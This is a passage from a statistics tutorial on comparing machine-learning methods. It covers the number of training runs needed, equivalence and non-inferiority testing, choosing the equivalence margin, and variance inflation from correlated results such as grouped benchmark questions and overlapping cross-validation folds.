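| 5 | 2.31 | 2.2 points | 46% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.4 points | 80% |

With three runs per method, the experiment misses a real improvement of 2 points about three times in four. When it does detect the improvement, it tends to overstate its size. The standard error of the gap between the methods is 1.2 points, so a measured gain generally has to be near 3.4 points to be significant. Somewhat smaller gains reach significance when the runs happen to lie close together, which makes the estimated standard deviation too low. The average measured gain among significant results is about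 3.2 points, or 1.6 times the true gain.

If researchers publish mainly their significant results, published gains will be too large on average, even if every experiment is honest and every test is correct. A group that retrains both methods is likely to find a smaller gain. It may conclude that the original result was false, when the method does help but by less than first reported.

Another common argument is that B is better because all three of its runs beat all three runs of A. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs belong to B. If the methods are identical, all 20 are equally likely, and one method takes the top three places in two of them. That is a probability of 10%, so a test that uses only the order of the scores cannot reach the 5% threshold with three runs each. With four runs each, the probability is 2/70, or 3%. A t-test can reach significance with three runs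 only because it also assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that.

Some researchers use a rule of thumb instead of a significance test. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained models of ink droplets with three seeds each and called a difference significant only if it exceeded twice the pooled SD. The usual 95% standard is two SEs of the difference, not two SDs. With three runs per method, the SE of the difference is the SD times √(2/3), so the cutoff is t = 2 / √(2/3) = 2.45. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.07, slightly looser than the usual 0.05. A 5% threshold would be 2.27 pooled SDs.

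The rule's false-positive rate, the share of comparisons between identical methods that pass it, also depends on the number of runs. It is 18% with two runs per method and only about 1% with five. With ten runs, the rule would reject a gain of 1.9 SDs, even though that is more than four SEs from zero. Hashemi and colleagues correctly compute the SD by dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 1. Dividing by n instead, a common default in numerical software, makes the SD of three runs 18% smaller and raises the false-positive rate to 12%.

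None of this affects Hashemi and colleagues' main result. They removed one term from the training objective and measured how well the model grouped similar shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.06, a gap of 13 pooled SDs. Three runs are enough to detect an effect that large, since they give 80% power for any gain above about 3.1 SDs, which for A and B would be 4.6 points.

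### Ten runs of one algorithm

Much of the early evidence on run counts came from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Small random differences early in training change what the program experiences next, so they can grow. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes experiments with two such algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, on simulated robots. The researchers averaged two groups of five runs that differed only in their random seeds, and the two averages did not necessarily agree.

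Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

The curves are better evidence than the p-value. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten. Even if one group contained the five best runs, a test based only on the runs' ranking would give p = 2/252, or about 0.008, so a value of 0.0016 must depend on further assumptions about the scores. A single split shows that averages of five runs of the same algorithm can be far apart, but not how often this happens.

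Reimers and Gurevych measured how much F1 scores vary between runs of the same method, using the 100,000 retrainings per task described earlier. An F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. In detecting events in text, two runs of the same method differed by more than 4.3 points in 5% of pairs, and the largest gap was 9 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, this implies an SD of about 1.6 points, close to that of methods A and B. For splitting sentences into phrases, the same calculation gives an SD of 0.1 points. Detecting a 1-point gain would take about 38 runs per method on the first task and only a few on the second, although both tasks used the same network.

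In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer brought power analysis to this field. They explained how the number of seeds determines the risk of false positives and missed differences, and warned that these calculations can be wrong when scores violate a test's assumptions. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), they compared the available tests on simulated scores and on real HalfCheetah runs of two newer algorithms. The comparisons included cases where the two methods' scores had different spreads or did not follow a bell curve.

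Too few runs can also miss occasional collapses. Two of the four runs in the GRPO experiment described earlier collapsed to 7.7%. If a method collapses in 20% of runs, the probability that none of three runs will collapse is 0.8³, or 51%. In that case, the researchers will report a high average with a small SD, and their data will not show the problem. With ten runs, the probability of missing it falls to 11%.

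Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied rankings on Atari 100k, a set of video games that a program must learn from 100,000 steps of play. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that comparing plain averages of five runs per game makes a useless change, such as added random noise, look beneficial more than half the time. About half is the expected rate when researchers declare the higher average the winner without a test, because identical methods rarely tie and each is equally likely to score higher. More importantly, several widely cited improvements on Atari 100k disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty.

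They recommended confidence intervals that come from resampling the runs separately for each game. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 20, 70, 71, 71, 72, 72, 73 and 73, the ordinary mean is 65.3, which is lower than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and gives 71.5.

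The interquartile mean helps when runs are few because one odd run cannot move it far. But it does not show that a user who trains the method once has a one-in-eight chance of a score like 20. For a method that sometimes collapses, researchers should report the share of collapsed runs alongside the interquartile mean.

### Which sources of variation to randomise

Besides choosing the number of runs, researchers must decide what should change from one run to the next, a question Bouthillier and colleagues considered. In the ideal experiment, researchers would draw new data, set new initial weights and repeat the hyperparameter search for every run. Few have the computing power for this because a search may itself take dozens of training runs. The usual shortcut is to search once and then retrain with new initial weights.

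Suppose that drawing new data adds 2 to the variance of a method's score, measured in squared points, and that new initial weights and a new search add 1 each. These proportions are roughly what Bouthillier and colleagues found. Any source that stays the same in all ten runs contributes its full variance to the error of the average, while the others contribute a tenth of theirs. The table shows the SE of a ten-run average, the SE that researchers would calculate from the spread of the ten scores, and the compute required if a search takes 50 training runs.

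| What changes between runs | Actual SE | SE from the spread | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1.8 points | 0.3 points | 60 |
| Initial weights and data | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 60 |
| Initial weights, data and search | 0.6 points | 0.6 points | 510 |

Drawing new data for each run requires no extra training and cuts the actual error by more than a third. The scores also spread out more, which reflects their true variation more accurately. Bouthillier and colleagues found that randomising more sources of variation after a single hyperparameter search brought the estimate closer to the ideal one, with 51 times less computation. The result still depends on the luck of that one search, so the error bar remains too narrow.

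To vary the data, they recommend drawing training examples at random with replacement and testing on the examples left out, instead of keeping one fixed test set. This suits a classifier with one pool of labelled data. Researchers fine-tuning a language model can resample the fine-tuning data the same way, though they usually have to keep the public benchmark as their test set.

Bouthillier and colleagues also suggest a measure that is easier to interpret than a p-value, the probability that one run of the new method beats one run of the old. For A and B, the gap between single runs has a mean of 2 points and an SD of 2.1, so B wins about 83% of the time. If the mean gap were half a point, B would win only about 59% of the time. The measure shows whether a gain is large enough to matter to someone who will train once, but researchers still need many runs to estimate it.

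### Later measurements

In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) retrained five kinds of language model 100 times each on up to three tasks: judging sentiment, spotting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and task, the F1 score had an SD above 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers in the field have treated gains of less than 0.02 as evidence of improvement. Detecting a gain of 0.02 with an SD of 0.075 would take about 220 runs per method. Resampling the test set gave SDs of around 0.015 or less in most cases, so error bars based on that resampling would have left out most of the variation.

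These SDs are probably higher than in a well-tuned experiment. Yuan and Zobel used one untuned learning rate for three of the model types. They give it as 2⁻⁵, about 0.03, which is over a thousand times the usual value for such models and may be a misprint for 0.00002. One of their fake-news models had an average recall of exactly 0.50 with no variation when they resampled the test set, which suggests that it gave every statement the same label. A method that often fails like this has a very large run-to-run variance. Yuan and Zobel answer the objection about tuning by arguing that nobody should pick a seed after seeing the results, but that argument does not apply to a learning rate.

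Researchers can make the opposite mistake by repeating runs on a single seed, which may show no variation. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training simulated robots, includes a test with five training runs on one seed and five on different seeds. The learning curves of the same-seed runs coincided, while those of the other five spread widely. Identical repeats are a useful check that the software is reproducible, but researchers who put the resulting SD of zero into the run-count formula would conclude that they need no repeats.

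### When retraining is too expensive

The main objection to repeating training runs is the computing time. Verma reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, so ten runs for each of two methods would take about 23 days. According to Verma, the leading published work of this kind uses 32-billion-parameter models, dozens of processors and two weeks of training. Twenty such runs, one after another, would take 40 weeks. Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing, so repeating it twenty times to settle a 2-point difference is impractical.

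The cost of training explains why some comparisons use only one run per method, but a single run leaves the same uncertainty whatever it cost. Researchers can still learn something about a large model without retraining it many times.

Researchers can repeat the comparison on a smaller model. Ten runs of the small model give a usable estimate of the standard deviation (SD), with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the large model has a similar SD, they can use this estimate to put an error bar on a single large run. With an SD of 1.5 points, a 2-point gap between two single runs has a 95% interval from about −2 to 6 points. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes both the spread and the gain carry over to the larger model.

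Checking that assumption also takes many runs. Verma concludes that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on model size, partly because one recipe gained 5.0 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.9 at 14 billion. Based on the standard deviations in the appendix, these gains have standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1 points. The gains differ by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.3, so the difference could easily be noise, even before counting variation from retraining.

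Researchers can also publish a confidence interval instead of a verdict on significance. If three runs of each method show a 2-point gain with a pooled SD of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points. Other groups can then pool their results with these, and three groups with three runs per method would together have the nine runs per method that the formula gives. Pooling works only if all three groups publish whatever they find. If each group publishes only significant results, about three in four such experiments will go unpublished, and the published gains will average about 3.2 points instead of 2.

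Researchers who can do only a few training runs can also get more information from each one by varying the data as well as the initial weights between runs, and by averaging over several answers to each question.

As a last resort, researchers can make a weaker claim about the two finished models instead of the two methods. Verma accepts single seeds for measurements of this kind, such as a test of speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by guessing several words ahead. The results varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 points across temperature settings, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 points without running a second seed. Verma does not extend this reasoning to a 2-point gain from training.

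## Reading "no significant difference" as "equally good"

An experiment with few training runs usually misses a small difference between two methods, and researchers sometimes then report that the methods perform equally well. Suppose B is cheaper than A but truly 2 points worse. With three runs per method and the SD of 1.5 points used so far, about three experiments in four will find no significant difference, and researchers who take this for equality will report that B matches A at lower cost. With two runs per method, they would make the same mistake 87% of the time. Researchers who claim equality this way therefore benefit from doing fewer runs, unlike those who claim an improvement.

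Claims that two methods perform equally well are common in computing research, according to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), which lists "same accuracy with less energy or compute" among the typical ones. Comparisons of equal methods tend to produce a p-value above 0.05, but so do weak experiments on unequal methods.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) compares five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, which makes 540 comparisons. The difference was not significant in 341 of them, but only 74 of those gave a 95% probability that the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Of the 74, 40 came from a single pair, two versions of the same decision-tree method. Without that pair, the share of non-significant comparisons that gave this probability falls from 22% to 12%.

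### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test assumes that the methods do not differ, while an equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least some margin and checks whether the data contradict this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces the approach to drug research, where a company may want to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. An experiment cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can rule out differences large enough to matter.

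Suppose that researchers train A and B ten times each, that B's average is 0.5 points lower, and that the SD is 1.5 points. The test then has four steps:

1. Before the experiment, fix the margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Here it is 2 points.
2. Compute the SE of the difference, 1.5 × √(2/10) = 0.67 points.
3. Test the measured difference against a true difference at each end of the margin. Against −2, t = (−0.5 + 2) / 0.67 = 2.2. Against +2, t = (−0.5 − 2) / 0.67 = −3.7.
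4. Accept equivalence only if both values are beyond the one-sided 5% threshold, which is 1.73 for ten runs per method.

Both values pass. The 90% confidence interval of the difference gives the same answer with less work. It runs from −1.7 to 0.7 points, which is inside the range from −2 to 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end of the range. The risk of wrongly accepting equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends at once. Krishnamachari's recipe uses a 95% interval, which lowers that risk to at most 2.5%.

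With three runs per method and the same scores, an ordinary t-test gives t = −0.4, which is far from significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to 2.1 points, so the experiment has not shown equivalence either. Even if the two averages had been identical, the interval would have extended 2.6 points on either side of zero.

To show that a method using fewer resources is good enough, researchers need only a non-inferiority test, which checks that the method isn't worse by more than a set margin. It doesn't matter if the method turns out better. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies this test to already trained models that write code, comparing compressed 4-bit versions with the most precise versions measured. The margin is 3 percentage points, or about 16 of 542 programming tasks. After a correction for testing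 several models, the p-value was below 0.001 for the model with 3 billion parameters but 0.051 for those with 1.5 and 7 billion, so the test narrowly failed to show non-inferiority for those two.

### A comparison with two runs per method

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applied the procedure to an earlier study of Knopov's. That study trained an image model twice with each of two methods and measured how well the trained models told familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

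The standard method's runs scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the new method's scored 0.7003 and 0.7155. The averages differ by 0.0056, with an SE of 0.0080. These runs don't show that the methods are equivalent to within a margin of 0.01, though many papers would describe the methods as on par. The equivalence test against the nearer limit gives t = (0.0056 − 0.01) / 0.0080 = −0.55 and p = 0.33. To show equivalence, the 90% interval would have to fit between −0.01 and 0.01. It runs from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times the width of that range, so either method could be better by three times the margin.

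The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. With two runs per method and a pooled SD of 0.0080, the interval typically extends about 0.023 to each side, more than twice the margin. The methods can pass the equivalence test only if the runs land unusually close together. When Knopov and Shvai simulated two identical methods with this SD, the methods passed in about 3% of the experiments.

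They also give a formula for the number of runs per method, where σ is the SD between runs and δ is the margin. For 80% power it is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 17 × σ² / δ²

The 1.645 is the one-sided 5% threshold. The other term is 1.28, not the 0.84 used for detecting a difference, because the test can fail if the estimate is either too high or too low, and each accounts for half of the 20% chance of failure. For this study the formula gives 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for estimating the SD. Cutting the margin to 0.005 raises the number to 45.

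All these counts assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the measured 0.0056, 12 runs per method would have only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. The count of 12 also depends on an SD estimated from four runs, and the required number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 into the hundreds or beyond. Knopov and Shvai call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their conclusion that two runs were too few is much firmer, because it holds for every plausible SD. Knopov also chose the margin while analysing the data, which is another reason to treat the study as an illustration.

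### Equivalence in larger collections of runs

Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on real training runs, using a public collection of 1,000 small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images (tiny photographs in ten categories). The networks were all trained with the same method, each with its own seed. Their accuracy averaged 49% with an SD of 1.4 points, and the scores were lopsided. A tenth of the networks scored at least 2 points below the median, and the worst scored 8 points below it.

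Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two groups of networks and compared them as if they came from different methods. For a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per method, and groups of that size passed the equivalence test 79% of the time. They then shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, so that a claim of equivalence would be false. At most 5.5% of these pairs passed, whatever the group size and margin. The test's error rate therefore stayed close to its intended level even though the scores did not follow a bell curve.

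A companion collection included ten runs each of Adam and SGD, two common rules for adjusting a model's weights, on matching seeds. The averages differed by 0.02 points, and the 90% interval of ±0.8 points was narrow enough to conclude that the two were equivalent within 1 point. Only 4% of the possible choices of two pairs from the ten would have led to the same conclusion.

The MultiBERTs are 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning them. In the table, MNLI and RTE test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 tests whether it can judge sentiment. The run counts are for independent runs and assume no true difference.

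| Test | SD between runs | Runs per method for a 1-point margin | Lead of the lower learning rate (90% interval) | Within 1 point? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.2 points | 5 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) | Yes | Yes |
| SST-2 | 0.5 points | 5 | 0.84 (0.67 to 1.01) | Undecided | Yes |
| RTE | 6.1 points | 636 | 9.8 (7.4 to 12.3) | No | No |

On MNLI the difference is significant because the interval excludes zero, but the two learning rates are still equivalent within a 1-point margin. On SST-2 the interval extends past that margin by 0.01 points. On RTE, showing equivalence within one point would be impractical because the test set has only 277 questions and fine-tuning is unstable.

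The formula should use the SD between runs on the shared test. Adding an allowance for the choice of questions would raise the count on SST-2 from 5 to 20, even though every run uses the same questions. Without that allowance, the conclusion applies only to that set of questions.

Researchers seldom know the standard deviation in advance, so Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tried this on the CIFAR-10 dataset with five runs per method and found that two-thirds of the pilots led to follow-up experiments with too few runs. The follow-up experiments reached only 60% to 66% power instead of 80%. Small samples underestimate the variance more often than they overestimate it, and even with ten pilot runs, there is about a 60% chance that none of them uses a seed from the worst 5%.

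Planning with the upper 80% confidence bound of the pilot variance raised the power to 78–80% and took about 50% more runs. With five pilot runs per method, this means multiplying the pilot variance by 1.74. If a pilot of A and B gave an SD of 1.5 points, the formula for a 2-point margin would then give about 17 runs per method instead of 10. Knopov and Shvai also advise using at least five runs whatever the formula gives, and leaving the pilot runs out of the final test.

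Even with this planning, a method that occasionally collapses may pass as equivalent to a reliable one if none of its few runs collapses.

### The region of practical equivalence

Williams, following Benavoli and colleagues, recommends a Bayesian analysis instead. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each possible difference was before the experiment. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior, which assigns a probability to every range of differences. The analyst also chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range around zero in which differences are too small to matter. If at least 95% of the posterior probability lies inside the region, the methods count as equivalent. If at least 95% lies beyond one end, one method is better by enough to matter. Otherwise the analyst reports that the result is inconclusive.

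Williams illustrates this with classifiers that detect whether a mouse is visible in a video. An ordinary test of logistic regression against a small neural network gives p = 0.38. The posterior gives a 66% probability that they are practically equivalent, 33% that logistic regression is better and 1% that the network is better. The result is undecided, but a careless reader of the p-value would have concluded that the two were equal.

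Benavoli and colleagues argue more broadly against significance tests. They object that researchers want the probability of a difference, which a p-value does not give, and that two classifiers are never exactly equal, so enough data will make any difference significant. In one of their comparisons, p fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 results instead of 15, although the difference was almost certainly smaller than one percentage point.

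These are good objections to testing against a difference of zero, but they apply much less to an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is large enough to matter. The Bayesian and equivalence calculations are also nearly the same. Benavoli and colleagues show that with a suitably uninformative prior, the posterior has the same shape as the t-distribution used in the t-test. For the ten runs each of A and B, the posterior puts 1.9% of the probability below −2 points and 0.1% above 2, which leaves 98% inside the region. For three runs each, it puts 14% below and 6% above, which leaves 80%. An equivalence test requires each outer share to be under 5%, while Williams's Bayesian rule is slightly stricter and requires their sum to be under 5%.

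Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, found the same agreement in simulations. They adjusted an equivalence test and two Bayesian procedures to have the same maximum false positive rate, and all three then declared equivalence almost equally often. Without that adjustment, the Bayesian procedures could be far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the procedure.

The approaches therefore differ mainly in what their results mean. An equivalence test limits how often researchers will wrongly declare equality over many experiments. The Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the particular comparison, which is easier to use in a decision, but readers have reason to accept it only if they accept the prior. Neither approach makes up for having too few runs. With an uninformative prior and Knopov's four runs, the probability that the difference lies within ±0.01 is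 only somewhat more than half.

### Choosing the margin

Both approaches depend on the width of the margin. Knopov and Shvai define it as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their case the new method was more complicated, and they judged that a gain of less than 0.01 in AUROC would not justify the extra work. Williams likewise suggests choosing the margin from knowledge of the problem, for example one percentage point of accuracy, but adds that the right choice depends on the accuracy level. A one-point gain removes a fifth of the errors at 95% accuracy but a twenty-fifth at 75%.

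For scores that are hard to interpret, Williams uses a standard region of practical equivalence that extends 0.1 times the SD of the paired differences on each side of zero. This is a poor rule for comparing training methods. The region is wider for a noisier pair of methods, which makes the definition of equality looser. It is also so narrow that, even when the average difference is exactly zero, it takes about 385 paired runs to put 95% of the probability inside it. Williams's mouse example has 176 observations, so the probability of equivalence could not have exceeded about 81%, which is too low to declare the classifiers equivalent. Campbell and Gustafson add that a margin based on the observed SD is invalid in an equivalence test, because the hypothesis must not depend on the data.

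Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that a margin set just outside the confidence interval always yields equivalence. The three-run interval for A and B runs from −3.1 to 2.1 points, so a margin of 3.2 would make them equivalent. Small changes in the margin can also change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of language-model designs, finds 5 of 10 pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss (a measure of prediction error) and all 10 at 0.03.

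A margin fixed in advance can also be too wide. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials in which the blood thinner ximelagatran met its preset margin of 2 percentage points against warfarin. The US drug regulator later judged the margin too wide and refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) concludes that researchers can rarely justify any single margin and should report the smallest one that their data support. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 3.1 points for three runs of A and B and 1.7 points for ten. Critics object that an identical second experiment would confirm such a margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the number is still a valid upper bound on the difference, and that a bound is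 more useful for decisions than a test result at a margin nobody can defend. For a cheaper method tested with three runs, the data support "within 3.1 points of the baseline" but not "matches the baseline".

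## Correlated results counted as independent

A bound such as "within 3.1 points of the baseline" is calculated as if the runs behind it were independent. Runs with different training seeds usually are, but many other results in a comparison aren't. Scores tend to rise and fall together when they come from questions about the same text, models trained on overlapping data, or one model tested on several benchmarks. Treating these scores as independent usually makes error bars too narrow. Correlation can also make a comparison more precise, as when both methods are tested on the same questions.

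### The variance of a weighted sum

The covariance of two results is the average, over many repetitions of the experiment, of the product of their distances from their own means. It is positive if the two results tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by the product of the two SDs gives the correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1. A covariance matrix S is a table with the variance of each result on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. If the scores of methods A and B each have an SD of 1.5 points and their correlation is 0.5, S is

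| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| B | 1.125 | 2.25 |

If c is the vector of weights in a weighted sum, the variance of that sum is

cᵀSc = the sum of cᵢ × cⱼ × Sᵢⱼ over all i and j

The formula multiplies each entry of the table by the weight of its row and the weight of its column, then adds up the products. For the difference B − A, the weights are −1 for A and 1 for B, which gives 2.25 − 1.125 − 1.125 + 2.25 = 2.25. The formula holds because the weighted sum's distance from its mean is the same weighted sum of the individual distances, and squaring it produces one product for every pair of distances.

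If n results are independent and have the same variance, every off-diagonal entry is zero, and the formula gives the variance of their average as that shared variance divided by n.

Now suppose that every pair has the same correlation r. The n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal are then r × variance, and the variance of the average becomes

variance × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If results have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, adding more of them never brings the variance of their mean below r times the variance of a single result. The mean of n such results is as precise as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

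When two results have equal variances and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2 × variance × (1 − r). A high correlation makes the difference less variable, because whatever the two results share cancels out. The table shows both effects for results with an SD of 1.5 points.

| Correlation r | SE of an average of ten | Independent results worth as much | SD of the difference between two |
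|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 0.2 | 0.8 points | 3.6 | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.1 points | 1.8 | 1.5 points |
| 0.9 | 1.4 points | 1.1 | 0.7 points |

The spread of the results does not reveal the problem, because positively correlated results lie close together. The variance calculated from their spread is on average only (1 − r) times the true variance of a single result, where r is the correlation between results. With r = 0.5, the SE calculated from ten results would typically be about 0.3 points, when the true SE is 1.1.

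### Questions that come in groups

DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so the results for one passage are correlated. The usual standard error doesn't account for this because its formula assumes the questions are independent.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that applies the formula cᵀSc with an estimated S. Each question's deviation is its score minus the average score. The estimated covariance of two questions is the product of their deviations if they are in the same group and zero if they are not. Calculating the standard error then means adding up the deviations within each group, squaring the totals, summing the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of questions.

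Suppose that a test has four questions on two passages, and that a model answers both questions correctly on one passage and both wrongly on the other. The average score is 0.5, and every question is 0.5 away from it. Without groups, the SE is √(4 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.25. With groups, the two totals are 1 and −1, and the SE is √(1 + 1) / 4 = 0.35. That is the SE of a test with two independent questions, which is what this test amounts to. (A real test needs far more than two groups for the estimate to be reliable.)

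Miller computed both kinds of SE for Anthropic models on three tests. RACE-H is another reading test, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two SEs.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Independent questions worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
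| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP therefore has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but contains about a third of the information, partly because it has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. If all groups have m questions, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between results in the same group. Solving for r gives roughly 0.5 within a DROP passage, 0.3 between translations of an MGSM problem and 0.1 within a RACE-H passage.

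If two research groups each report an SE of 0.44 on DROP and their models differ by 2 points, the gap appears to be 3.2 times the SE of the difference. With the clustered SEs, it is 1.1 times. Miller concludes that Meta's Llama 3 report probably gave overly narrow confidence intervals for its reading-comprehension tests.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. When question difficulty is uniform, as in the earlier case, the correlation between two answers to the same question is 1/3, because the item variance of 1/12 is a third of the total variance of 1/4. Ten answers to each of 500 questions are therefore equivalent to 5,000 / (1 + 9/3) = 1,250 independent answers. The software in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) computes clustered intervals for both kinds of group. Miller's factor of three comes from questions that share a passage, although the accompanying paper attributes it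 to repeated answers.

The largest reduction is in an example from Williams, a comparison of classifiers that detect whether a mouse is visible in a video. The test set had 20,343 examples, one for each mouse in each second of film. They came from 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip, and a mouse that is hidden in one second is usually hidden in the next. Williams averaged the scores within each combination and treated the averages as 176 observations. Williams calls this conservative because the seconds within a clip add some information.

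With 176 observations, the comparison of logistic regression with the small neural network gave t = 0.87, far from significant. If the seconds within a clip were almost perfectly correlated, a test on all 20,343 rows would have multiplied t by nearly √(20,343 / 176) = 10.8, to about 9. The test would have shown a highly significant difference between two classifiers that performed about equally well.

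### Cross-validation folds that share training data

When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held out for testing. In ten-fold cross-validation of 1,000 examples, they divide the examples into ten blocks of 100 and test on each block after training on the other nine, which gives ten scores. These scores are correlated because any two training sets share 800 of their 900 examples, and each test block belongs to the training data of the other nine models. Computing a standard error as if the scores came from ten independent experiments is therefore a mistake.

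Even correlations too small to detect by looking at the errors matter, because so many pairs of examples contribute to the variance of the average. If the errors on every pair of the 1,000 examples had a correlation of 0.001, the variance would be 1 + 999 × 0.001 ≈ 2 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can get the variance right on average for every kind of data. The covariance matrix of the errors has only three distinct values. They are the variance v of a single error, the covariance w of two errors in the same block, and the covariance b of two errors in different blocks. With n examples in blocks of m, cᵀSc gives the variance of the average error as

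(v + (m − 1)w + (n − m)b) / n

An estimate of this variance has to use the squares and products of the observed errors. If the true average error is μ, the square of one error averages v + μ², the product of two errors in the same block averages w + μ², and the product of two errors in different blocks averages b + μ². To reproduce the formula, the total weights on these three kinds of term must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, so the estimate is too high by exactly μ² on average. Cancelling μ² would require weights that add up to 0, so no set of weights can both reproduce the formula and cancel μ². The results of a single cross-validation therefore cannot show whether a method has a high error rate or was unlucky in a way that affected all the folds. Bengio and Grandvalet found that estimates that ignore the overlap can grossly understate the variance.

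Researchers can still use an approximate correction. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed new variance estimates that take the choice of training set into account. The best-known one assumes that the scores from two random splits of the data have a correlation equal to the share of the data held out for testing. If s is the SD of the K scores, the spread formula above then gives the variance of their average as

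s² × (1/K + test size / training size)

where the usual calculation has s²/K. Suppose that B beats A by 2 points on average over ten random splits, with a tenth of the data held out each time, and that the SD of the ten differences is 2.5 points. The usual SE is 2.5 / √10 = 0.8, which gives t = 2.5 and a significant result. The corrected SE is 2.5 × √(1/10 + 1/9) = 1.1, and t = 1.7 is not significant. With 100 splits and the same averages, the usual t would rise to 8, while the corrected one would be 2.3. Without the correction, researchers could make almost any difference significant by splitting the same data more often.

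The assumption also implies that additional splits soon stop helping. If each split holds out a fifth of the data, r is 0.2, and any number of splits is worth at most five independent ones. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) tested this by measuring how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of many splits. After 200 splits of simulated data, the factor was 4.8 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, which is close to the predicted limit of five. It was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws random features at every fit. On real data (tissue scans and customer reviews), it reached about 11 after 20 splits.

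The correlation between results from different splits depends on the method as well as on the split. Eve and colleagues estimate it as the share of data held out times the correlation between two models' errors on the test examples they share. Two ridge regressions trained on overlapping data are nearly the same model and make the same errors, so the correlation between their results stays near 0.2. Two neural networks trained on overlapping data make partly different errors, which average out. If averaging over 200 splits reduces the variance by a factor of 15, the correlation is about 0.06. Researchers can estimate the correlation after three to five splits and stop early if it is high.

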